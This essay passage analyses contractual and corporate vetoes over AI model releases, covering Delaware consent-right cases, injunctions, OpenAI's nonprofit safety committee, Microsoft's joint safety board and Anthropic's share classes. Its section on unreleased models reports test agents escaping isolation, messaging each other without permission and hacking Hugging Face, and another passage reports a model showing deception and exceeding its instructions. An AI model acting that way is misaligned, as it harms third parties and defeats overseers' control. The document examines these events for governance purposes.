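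Above all, ION could have avoided the veto. It could have made the note non-convertible, in which case it would not have been a security, or the parent company could have borrowed the full $40 million itself. Either change would probably have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in professional fees, so ION would have preferred to pay Fletcher a reasonable sum. ION had paid its existing lenders 0.25 percent for agreeing to the new loan, and 0.75 percent for an earlier amendment. Strine assumed that Fletcher would have held out for the higher rate:

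0.0075 × $40,000,000 = $300,000

On this reasoning, a veto is worth little more than the company's cheapest way around it.

### A holder with no price

The same method would work badly for a foundation that sued after a developer launched a model without its consent. A judge would ask what the developer would have paid for that consent, and the foundation's honest answer would be that no sum would have been enough. Fletcher similarly insisted that it would never have taken much less than $78 million, and ION argued that the other parties would therefore have restructured the loan and paid Fletcher nothing. Strine awarded $300,000 only because he assumed that Fletcher would have compromised. If the foundation named a price to improve its claim, it would be admitting that it would have allowed the release of a dangerous model for money.

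The foundation would also struggle to show a loss. Strine cites *Zimmerman v. Crothall*, a 2013 case in which a company repeatedly breached an investor's veto. The court awarded $1 because the transactions had been fair and had not harmed the investor. A foundation with ordinary preferred stock might even profit from a launch it had tried to stop, and one with a golden share has no financial stake to lose. The people whom the model endangers are not parties to the contract, so a court would not count their losses in the damages.

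If a contract sets the price of going ahead without consent, a court doesn't have to imagine a negotiation. *Leaf Invenergy Company v. Invenergy Renewables LLC* (Traynor, 2019) describes a clause that barred Invenergy, a wind energy developer, from selling a large part of its assets without the consent of an investor, Leaf, unless it paid Leaf a set multiple of its investment. Invenergy made a $1.8 billion sale without getting consent or paying Leaf that amount. The trial judge awarded Leaf $1, reasoning that the sale had not hurt Leaf and that Invenergy had committed an "efficient breach," meaning that it gained more by breaking the contract than it would owe in damages. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision and awarded Leaf about $126 million, on condition that Leaf give up its stake.

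The court read Leaf's clause as allowing the company to proceed with either consent or payment. A release veto that worked the same way would let a rich developer pay to launch without consent, though a large enough sum might deter developers from doing so.

### Going ahead after a refusal

Red Leaf Resources, which was trying to extract oil from shale, did ask for consent. Its investor Xerion, another hedge fund, held most of the Series A preferred stock, which gave holders a veto over thirteen categories of action. In 2016 the oil company Total decided to leave a joint venture with Red Leaf, and by January 2017 it had agreed to pay $85 million and return its Red Leaf shares. One of Xerion's vetoes covered transactions that benefited a director's affiliates. An officer of Total's subsidiary sat on Red Leaf's board, so Red Leaf's own lawyers advised that Xerion had to consent.

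Xerion refused. It later offered to consent if Red Leaf returned some capital to its investors, but the two sides could not agree on terms. Red Leaf's general counsel had meanwhile asked the company's outside lawyers for a plan to close the deal without Xerion. The lawyers gave an opinion that the settlement complied with the Series A terms, but included no reasoning. Red Leaf closed the deal on March 28, 2017, and Xerion sued two days later.

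In *PWP Xerion Holdings III LLC v. Red Leaf Resources, Inc*, Laster (2019) ruled without a trial that Red Leaf had violated two of Xerion's vetoes. Red Leaf's settlement needed Xerion's consent both because it benefited a director's affiliate and because it materially changed Red Leaf's business plan. Red Leaf's executives testified that the plan had always been to develop, commercialize and license the company's technology. Laster answered that this described the business, while a plan sets out the steps for carrying it out. The directors' good faith was no defense, because a board can fulfill its duties to stockholders and still break a contract.

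Red Leaf avoided breaching a third veto, over buying back its own stock, because it made the return of Total's shares conditional on Xerion's consent and so had not yet authorized the buyback. Xerion's veto covered "authorizing" an action as well as "effecting" it, and Laster thought a company could probably breach such wording by claiming to have authorized a buyback and moving toward completing it. This wording would suit the holder of a safety veto better than NVCA's "effect," since the holder might be able to sue once the board approved a launch, before the model was released.

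Laster ruled almost 31 months after the deal closed and left damages to be decided later. An AI developer might release several newer models before such a ruling.

### Objecting in time

A veto holder can lose its remedy by seeming to accept the breach. Under the doctrine of acquiescence, someone who knows about an act and treats it as valid cannot challenge it later. Open Casebook's *6 Term Sheets* includes a Delaware Supreme Court ruling on the founder of Allegro, an energy software company, who challenged his removal as chief executive. The court held that the removal was at most voidable and that his acquiescence barred the challenge.

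Suppose the foundation learns in May that the developer plans to launch a model in July without asking for its consent. The foundation should object in writing in May. If it helps plan the launch and objects only in August, the developer will argue that the foundation acquiesced. Having allowed earlier launches is less of a problem. Red Leaf pointed to several occasions when Xerion could have asserted a veto but didn't, and Laster held that silence in different circumstances did not prevent Xerion from asserting its rights over the settlement.

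Delay can defeat a claim even if the holder never appeared to consent. It can help a holder when someone challenges the validity of an old veto, but it hurts a holder trying to enforce one. Fletcher waited two months, which was too long. A holder seeking only money may have more time. The trial judge in Leaf's case held that Leaf did not have to seek an injunction before the sale closed, because it had clearly told Invenergy that the sale needed Leaf's consent and Invenergy had chosen to take the risk.

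### When refusing becomes control

Fletcher also tried to exploit its veto. It thought the BGP deal was good for ION and bought more ION securities after the announcement, but it wanted a payment nearly twice the size of the loan. Strine criticized this as coercion but did not treat it as a breach of duty to the other stockholders.

A stockholder may ordinarily refuse consent for its own reasons. In *Red Leaf*, Laster quotes a 1987 ruling that stockholders' motives may be "determined by whim or caprice," as long as they violate no duty to other stockholders. Xerion's board representative had voted for the settlement, subject to Xerion's consent, but Xerion was still free to refuse.

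A stockholder owes duties to the others if it controls the company, generally or in a particular transaction. In *Superior Vision v. ReliaStar* (2006), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a large stockholder does not gain control merely by using a contractual right that limits what the company can do. It added that such rights, together with a large stake and other factors, might amount to control, especially if the holder used them to coerce the board. In *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*, Laster (2018) quoted both points and found that one investor did have control.

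Basho was a young database company that was losing money and could not borrow from ordinary lenders, so it had to keep selling new stock. Georgetown, an investment vehicle that Chester Davenport controlled, first invested in 2011. The next year it bought most of the Series F preferred stock, which carried a veto over any new stock of equal or senior rank. Davenport wrote that Georgetown was now "the sole life line of the Company for money." He planned to demand total control in return for another $5 million and then force a quick sale.

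In the fall of 2012, the venture capital firm Updata offered to invest $10 million in Basho at a valuation of $71 million. Georgetown refused consent and offered a loan instead. It blocked an investment from Tokyo Electron until Basho accepted the loan, and later blocked a third investor. It then delayed payments under the loan and threatened to stop them. By January 2013, Basho had to accept a Series G round on Georgetown's terms, which gave Georgetown full control.

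Laster held that Georgetown had controlled Basho for the purposes of this financing. Georgetown and Davenport therefore had to prove that the terms were entirely fair, and they failed. He ordered them to pay $17,490,650 in damages, plus interest. Basho collapsed after the financing, and its stock became worthless. Laster ordered Georgetown, Davenport and a Georgetown employee on Basho's board to pay a further $2,778,228 for self-interested decisions made after the financing. Davenport appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court and lost (*Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC*, 2019).

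Laster reassured venture investors that Georgetown's use of its veto would not have been enough by itself. Georgetown also had two board seats, and it had misled people about its intentions, interfered with Basho's managers, influenced the investment bank helping Basho raise money, and threatened those who resisted.

A foundation that only refused to approve one model would be much closer to the stockholder in *Superior Vision*. Its position would be weaker if it was also the developer's main lender and the developer was running out of cash. If it blocked the launch of the developer's only new product, turned away other investors, and then offered a rescue in exchange for control of the board, its conduct would look like Georgetown's, even if it sincerely believed the model was dangerous. The foundation would be safer asking only for things that make the model less dangerous, such as more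 testing or a stronger safeguard.

Delaware's legislature has since reduced this risk by amending section 144 of the corporation statute in 2025 to define a controlling stockholder. A stockholder that has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now counts as controlling only if it has at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to give it the equivalent of majority power. A foundation with a golden share would normally have far less than a third of the votes. The definition applies to corporations, so a foundation with a veto in an LLC would need to check what duties the operating agreement imposes.

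### Stopping a release before it happens

How much a court can repair after a launch depends on how the developer released the model. A judge can order the developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers. But a criminal would still have any malicious code the model had already written, and a competitor could still train its own model on answers it had collected.

Such an order would achieve almost nothing once the weights are published, because anyone with a copy can pass it on or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A judge could order the developer to take down the download page, but an injunction generally binds only the parties and those who act with them. The court might not be able to identify most of the people with copies, let alone reach those in other countries.

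The foundation therefore needs an injunction before the launch. If the developer ignores the injunction, it is also in contempt of court and the judge can fine it until it obeys, whereas under the contract alone it might owe only $1 in damages for ignoring the veto.

The foundation can only ask for an injunction if it knows about the launch. Fletcher waited three months for a decision on its request. Judges can act much faster in an emergency, and may grant a temporary restraining order to preserve the status quo for a few days until a fuller hearing. But if the developer gives notice on Friday of a launch on Monday, the foundation has one weekend to find lawyers, gather evidence and reach a judge. A clause that requires earlier notice would make the veto much easier to enforce.

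To get a preliminary injunction, the foundation would have to show that it was reasonably likely to win at trial, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that this harm outweighed the harm an injunction would do to the developer. Its chance of winning at trial depends mostly on whether the veto clearly covers the launch.

Having no price for its consent would help the foundation show irreparable harm. The judge in Fletcher's case thought money would be enough because ION could have bought the consent. A foundation that exists to prevent dangerous releases, and has never sold its consent, can argue that no payment would replace its power to refuse. The developer would reply that any harm would fall on the public, not the foundation. If the foundation had ever approved a model in exchange for a donation, the developer would also cite that as evidence that its consent has a price.

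The balance of harms would depend on the developer's finances. A wealthy developer might lose some revenue and a few weeks' lead over its competitors, which is less serious than the default that ION faced. A struggling developer could make ION's argument, particularly if it had already signed up customers for the new model.

In many contracts, the parties agree in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair, and that the holder may seek an injunction without proving a financial loss. Delaware judges often accept such a clause as sufficient proof of that harm, but they can disregard it if the facts plainly do not support it. Such a clause would not have guaranteed Fletcher an injunction, because the judge also relied on Fletcher's delay and the danger to ION.

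A Delaware court normally requires a veto holder seeking an injunction to post security, which can compensate the developer if the injunction turns out to be wrong. For a major model launch, the developer might ask for more security than a small foundation could raise. The contract can also include the developer's agreement not to ask for security, or to accept a small fixed amount, though the judge has the final say.

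## Which AI companies already have consent rights over releases?

The clearest example is OpenAI, where a committee of the nonprofit parent's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests. Microsoft and OpenAI also once had a joint safety board whose approval either company needed before deploying a very capable model, although Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without that approval. Anthropic has given special rights to a trust and to several classes of stock, but the summary in its 2026 prospectus includes no veto over a model launch.

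### How OpenAI's nonprofit got its vetoes

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a commercial arm under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with only a minority stockholder's powers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised version, in return for 20 commitments. The revised version gives the nonprofit approval rights over safety decisions. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had criticized the original plan, calls these rights the most important change.

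OpenAI needed the attorneys general to allow its restructuring, so they had more leverage than a foundation that has to persuade existing investors.

Paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists six actions for which OpenAI's operating company, now a public benefit corporation, needs the nonprofit's prior written approval. The nonprofit keeps these vetoes for as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N.

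| The PBC needs approval to | Could this veto stop a model launch? |
|---|---|
| Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines | Only if the guidelines contain a rule about launches that the company wants to change |
| Amend the part of its charter that states its mission | No |
| Agree to or complete a merger or similar deal, or sell material assets | It might cover selling a model's weights, but not offering a product |
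| Issue more Class N shares | No |
| Create or issue new stock that votes on directors, with some exceptions | No |
| Change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | No |

None of the six vetoes mentions a model or a launch. They protect the nonprofit's position in the company, much as a venture investor's vetoes would, and their wording avoids some common drafting problems. OpenAI needs approval even to sign a merger agreement, which it would not need under NVCA's wording, "effect." The last veto covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise," which is similar to the phrase the court relied on in the *Avatex* case.

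That veto doesn't explicitly cover converting to a Nevada corporation, as Trade Desk did, so a judge might have to decide whether "or otherwise" includes conversions. It also excludes changes that hurt every class of stock equally.

### The committee's power to halt a release

The nonprofit's say over launches comes from paragraphs 9 and 11. Under paragraph 9, the nonprofit and the PBC must sign a contract giving the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

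In some ways this is more than a consent right, because the committee can also demand a stronger safeguard. The PBC's charter also supports the committee by requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who sided with the committee against a profitable launch would be following the charter.

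The power could also be weaker than it sounds because the committee may only have authority to halt launches, in which case each launch goes ahead unless the committee acts in time. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval for every launch, the committee can block one by not responding, as an investor can. The memorandum describes the power both ways and leaves the details to the contract.

Some evidence suggests that the committee makes a decision before each major launch. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, has also testified about a "final review" of models. But even if OpenAI regularly asks the committee before a launch, only the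 contract can show whether it has a duty to do so.

It is also unclear whether "halting the release" includes withdrawing a model that customers already use. Even if it does not, the committee could probably force a withdrawal by requiring a safety measure that the company can carry out only by switching the model off.

The arrangement fits section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation statute well, because the nonprofit is a stockholder. But the two parties to the contract can agree to change it, and their boards have almost the same members, so they could weaken the committee's rights without persuading anyone else. The Class N vetoes may not prevent this, because the last one protects the nonprofit only as a holder of Class N shares.

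Notice requirements provide some protection, though they don't give California's Attorney General a veto. OpenAI must promptly give the Attorney General the contract and any material amendments, and the nonprofit must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for those changes, so a day's warning might be enough. Certain other changes, including any that materially reduce the rights of the Class N shares, require at least 21 days' notice.

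However, the Attorney General can take disputes under the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Committee members also have less freedom than an investor with a veto, because as directors of a charity they owe duties to its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

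Delaware secured much the same terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee's power to halt releases in nearly the same words as California's memorandum. The press release does not mention the contract, but Delaware's formal statement includes the committee's approval right, according to a September comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026). Delaware's Attorney General represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, in OpenAI's case, everyone. Officials in both states can therefore watch over the committee's power, although the public knows much less about it than they do.

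By September 2026 OpenAI had not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's authority. It also had not yet published its first annual report on progress toward its mission, which was due about a year after its restructuring in late October 2025. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in that report the relevant wording of the contract, the committee's resources, and when and how it had delayed or halted a release.

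The campaign also wanted confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. Unlike most investors' vetoes, the Class N vetoes should continue after a listing, because they last as long as the nonprofit keeps its shares. Whether the committee's rights would also continue depends on the contract, which is unpublished.

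### Two formal requests for delay

The best public evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's trial testimony in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to a transcript dated May 12, 2026, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said it had also asked for information or data many other times before its final review, and that these requests had delayed models too. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

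Kolter testified to this in court and was the person best placed to know, so there is little reason to doubt that the delays happened. They show that OpenAI's staff will hold a launch when the committee asks. But Kolter described requests for delay rather than refusals, and Not For Private Gain notes that the public lacks details of when and why the committee made them. A company that accepts a two-week delay might still fight an order to abandon its most valuable product.

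The informal delays may matter more in practice. A committee that cannot approve a model until it has seen the test results gives the company a reason to run the tests properly and early. Venture investors have a similar influence when a company drops a plan because it expects them to refuse consent, and there is rarely a public record of this.

### Harm from a model that nobody had released

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The tests involved about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents found a way to exchange messages without permission, and around 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible,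 and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

A veto over releases would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models and so would not have asked for consent. The decisions that mattered were how to isolate the models, how closely to watch them, and whether to continue after the first warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 people responding to suspicious activity linked it to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7.

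OpenAI's committee might have been able to intervene at that point, because its authority covers safety practices in "model development and deployment," not only releases. But nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. Since a committee can't stop a test it hasn't heard about, the incident suggests that a safety holder needs information as much as it needs a veto.

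Other developers have had similar, apparently less serious problems. Models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after the companies accidentally left them in environments that were not properly isolated.

### What the critics say, and what OpenAI has done since

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is equipped to use its power. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC, though it had hired people to make grants. During the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

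The lack of announcements is weak evidence about staffing, since OpenAI could have assigned people to the committee without saying so. The memorandum requires the PBC to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. If the committee is short of staff, it may be because the nonprofit has not asked for more. Kolter can also attend the PBC's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Taylor's comments are harder to discount, because they suggest that the chair of both boards did not think of the nonprofit as a safety overseer.

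The overlap between the boards is better documented. When the campaign published its critique, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. A director on both boards could approve a commercial plan that depended on an October launch, then help oversee, for the nonprofit, a committee that might stop the launch. These directors must take annual training on their separate duties, but they still have the same interests in both roles.

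The campaign's third complaint is that OpenAI has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Launching a new flagship model clearly does, but it is less clear whether signing a contract with the Pentagon does, and the campaign asks whether the committee reviewed the one OpenAI signed. If OpenAI chooses which decisions to send to the committee, it could avoid review of a disputed one by reading the term narrowly.

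The committee's benchmark is also out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to halt a launch. The framework defers the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a later update, which OpenAI had not written when it decided that its new model, Astra, had critical hacking capabilities. The committee can go beyond the framework, so the missing update did not limit its power, but it left the committee without an agreed standard for one of the most dangerous models it has had to consider. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would add new safeguards and update the framework.

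OpenAI has since dealt with part of the complaint about overlapping boards. On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

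Christiano does not sit on the PBC's board, so two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve only the nonprofit. The appointment met a commitment to have a second such director within a year, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement. It gave the committee more expertise but did not settle the questions about staff or scope. Сизов reports that OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the summer's incidents.

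### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking for further directions.

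The available accounts suggest that OpenAI itself decided to stop the launch. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. It quotes Jain but does not mention the committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, a commentary in the AI newsletter Transformer, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral." The committee may have been involved privately, but nobody has publicly credited it with stopping the launch.

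The case therefore shows that a developer can hold back a model on its own, even at some disadvantage to itself. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. The case is much weaker evidence about the committee's veto. Staff may have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the veto helped, or they may have decided to withdraw it without considering the committee.

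Jackson approves of the decision but argues that no private company should make it, because each has a strong financial reason to release the best model on the market. Jackson would prefer governments to assess new models before release. The argument about financial incentives also applies to OpenAI's committee, though less strongly, because its members have a legal duty to put the mission first and two attorneys general can check on them.

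The scrapped launch also suggests that a refusal is of little use unless new versions of the model need separate approval. OpenAI said it would build later versions from the same underlying model while it worked on the safety problems. If the committee had formally refused GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI might have come back a few weeks later with the same base model, some extra training and a new name.

### The joint board with Microsoft

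OpenAI's earlier arrangement with Microsoft was closer to a reserved matter in a joint venture. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, and OpenAI said in 2023 that this board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4. Unlike the Class N vetoes, this arrangement specifically covered model deployment.

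Microsoft skipped the joint board's review in an early test of GPT-4. In late 2022, months before OpenAI announced the model, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

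OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval from an employee rather than from management. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the employee stopped one director in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

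The test in India was small, and Microsoft might have considered it part of development. But it gave ordinary users access to an unreleased model, which is what a release veto is meant to control. Either the companies defined deployment too narrowly, leaving room to exclude a limited trial, or the definition covered the trial and Microsoft ignored it without any known penalty.

The joint board's deeper weakness was that Microsoft and OpenAI both wanted GPT-4 to reach customers quickly. Reserved matters work in a joint venture because the partners' interests differ, so each has a reason to object when the other breaks the rules. Here, either company could have complained about a launch that skipped the review, but neither had much to gain by complaining. The people the review was meant to protect were not parties to the agreement.

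### Anthropic's trust and its other stockholders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. This power gives the Trust control of the board but not a veto over specific actions.

The Class T shares also carry what Anthropic calls protective provisions. In its 2023 public description of the trust, Anthropic said these provisions required the company to notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Unlike the consent rights that venture investors hold under the same name, notice alone would not let the trustees stop the company. The requirement also probably doesn't cover an ordinary model launch, since launching models is the company's normal business.

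An earlier version of Anthropic's charter had something closer to a reserved list. It required approval from either the preferred director or 61 percent of the directors for matters on a list that Anthropic did not publish. On a board of five, three directors are only 60 percent, so a listed decision would have needed four votes if the preferred director did not approve it. The preferred director could therefore have blocked it with the help of one colleague, but not alone.

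Nobody outside the company could tell whether the list included model launches. A public charter is much less useful to outsiders if its important terms are in a private document. If the list resembled the one in NVCA's 2024 investors' rights agreement, it would have covered matters such as executive pay and borrowing, but not products.

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, hold non-voting shares, so neither can use a stockholder vote to block or force a launch. This may suit both the investors and Anthropic, because regulators look closely at large technology companies that gain influence over AI developers. Any power Amazon or Google has over releases would have to come from their commercial contracts, since both sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

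Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October for its stock market listing, sets out a new share structure.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes, as the prospectus summarizes them |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the total on general stockholder matters |
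| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |

(Anthropic's Class N has nothing in common with OpenAI's. At OpenAI the letter belongs to the nonprofit's controlling shares, and at Anthropic to shares without a vote.)

The biggest change is the single Class F share, which gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes, enough to in effect veto any proposal that needs a majority of the general stockholder vote, such as a merger. But stockholders do not vote on model launches, so the share gives the founders no new right over releases. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, have far more influence over launches through their jobs as chief executive and president.

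The Class T shares do not vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The trust should still have the class vote that Delaware law provides on charter amendments that harm the class. By default, that vote does not extend to mergers, as Warner's preferred stockholders found.

All five share classes in the prospectus's summary are common stock, as is usual when a company goes public. If no preferred stock remains, there is no preferred director to approve the matters on the old list.

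None of the rights in that summary explicitly covers model launches. The nearest equivalent is still the trust's approval of certain risk reports under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The trust could delay some launches by refusing that approval. But the policy is voluntary and Anthropic can revise it, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit must notify California's Attorney General before materially changing its committee's authority.

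## Who could hold a safety veto, and would they use it well?

A veto over releases works only if its holder is willing to block a launch that many people would profit from. The holder could be an investor, a business partner, a trust, an evaluator or a government, and each has its own reasons not to use the veto.

| Possible holder | What it wants | What it can see | Its main legal duties | What might make it sell, trade or neglect the veto |
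|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with a mission | Safe models, and a return on its money | Financial data, and board papers if it negotiated for them | To its own backers or charitable purpose | A payment, a rising share price, or a need to sell its shares |
| Commercial partner, such as a cloud company | Models to sell, or time for its own models to catch up | Often a lot of technical detail | To its own stockholders, and to the developer under their contracts | Cheaper or exclusive access to the models |
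| Nonprofit or trust with no economic stake | Its stated purpose, and a good name for its trustees | Whatever the company has to tell it | To its purpose | Fear for the company's survival, or too little time and staff |
| Outside evaluator | Fees, a reputation for accuracy, and more access | Test results, and often the model itself | Mostly what its contract requires | The risk of losing a client |
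| Government | Security, jobs, votes, and a lead over other countries | Potentially a great deal, if it can compel disclosure | Those in public law | A change of leader, or a concession on another matter |

A trust looks the most promising, but trustees with no money at stake have also agreed to things that their vetoes existed to prevent.

### Why an investor's consent is for sale

A venture investor uses a veto to protect the value of its stake, so enough money can fully compensate it for waiving the veto. Suppose a developer wants to issue new senior stock that would cost one fund $10 million and benefit everyone else by $50 million. Any payment to the fund between those two figures leaves both sides better off. If the company makes such a payment to win the fund's consent, the veto has worked well. If the fund could never sell its consent, it would block the stock issue, and a net gain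 of $40 million would be lost.

An investor who holds a safety veto can profit by consenting to a launch that mostly harms other people. Suppose a launch would earn the developer $2 billion and cause $10 billion of expected harm to outsiders, who could recover only a tenth of that in court. After compensating them, the developer would still gain $1 billion. A fund that owns 5 percent of the developer would gain $50 million by consenting, although the launch would leave the world $8 billion worse off.

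If a launch earns *G*, causes harm *H*, and the developer must pay for a fraction *k* of that harm, an investor with a share *s* of the company gains *s*(*G* − *kH*). An investor that cares only about returns would therefore veto the launch only when *kH* is greater than *G*. The size of its stake doesn't affect that choice, so a larger investor would be no more likely to veto a harmful launch.

A mission-minded investor also cares about the harm itself, but refusing a release is expensive for it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 percent of the business. If a refusal lowered OpenAI's value by $1 billion, the foundation would have $260 million less for its charitable work. Its directors could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the refusal. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita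 of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on the boards of both the foundation and the business, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

### What a cloud partner knows, and what regulators would ask

A cloud company that works closely with a developer would be one of the best-informed holders of a veto. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained equity and revenue-sharing rights and, to varying degrees, rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The staff warned that the partnerships could give the companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get.

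But a cloud company usually earns money when its partner launches a model, which helps explain why neither Microsoft nor OpenAI enforced their joint safety review of GPT-4. If the cloud company also builds its own models, as Google does, it may want to delay its partner's launch for commercial reasons. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it refused a launch for those reasons or out of concern for safety.

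Competition regulators might treat the veto as a form of control. Under EU merger rules, a veto over new product lines can help to give a partner joint control. If the partner did gain joint control, and the companies' sales were large enough, the companies would have to notify the European Commission and wait for clearance before completing the deal.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, a lower threshold than joint control. It considers shares, board seats and commercial ties together. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. In November 2024 it had found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. If Google had held a right to block Anthropic's launches,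 that conclusion would have been harder to reach.

A rival's veto could also conflict with competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals about when to launch products. A charity that sells no AI should have much less trouble with either set of rules.

Foreign holders may also face a national security review. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can examine deals that give a foreigner control through a special share or a contract, even without a majority stake. Such reviews can be slow. In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel. President Biden prohibited the deal in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it with conditions that June (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). A Canadian foundation seeking only a release veto would be asking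 for far less than Nippon Steel did, but it would still have to allow time for questions about who funds it and directs its decisions.

### The Reuters trustees

For more than forty years, the news agency Reuters has given a veto to people with no financial interest in it. Its newspaper owners adopted principles of independence, integrity and freedom from bias in 1941. When they listed the company on the stock market in 1984, they created a second company, whose directors are called trustees, to hold a single Founders Share and uphold the principles.

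According to The Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018), the share let the trustees limit any shareholder to 15 percent of Reuters and veto certain changes to the company's constitution. A shareholder that exceeded the limit would lose the votes on its holding until Reuters' board had sold the excess.

The trustees used this power against Rupert Murdoch, the newspaper owner, who was then a director of Reuters and had built up a stake above 15 percent. They suggested that he sell the excess himself, since he might get a better price, and warned that they would sell it if he didn't, so he sold. This account comes from Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a later chairman of the trustees, in The Baron's *Principles and power*, an interview by a former Reuters journalist. Ellemann-Jensen was not a trustee at the time and had heard the story from his predecessor, but the Founders Share Company also says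 the trustees defeated attacks on Reuters' independence by refusing to relax the limit.

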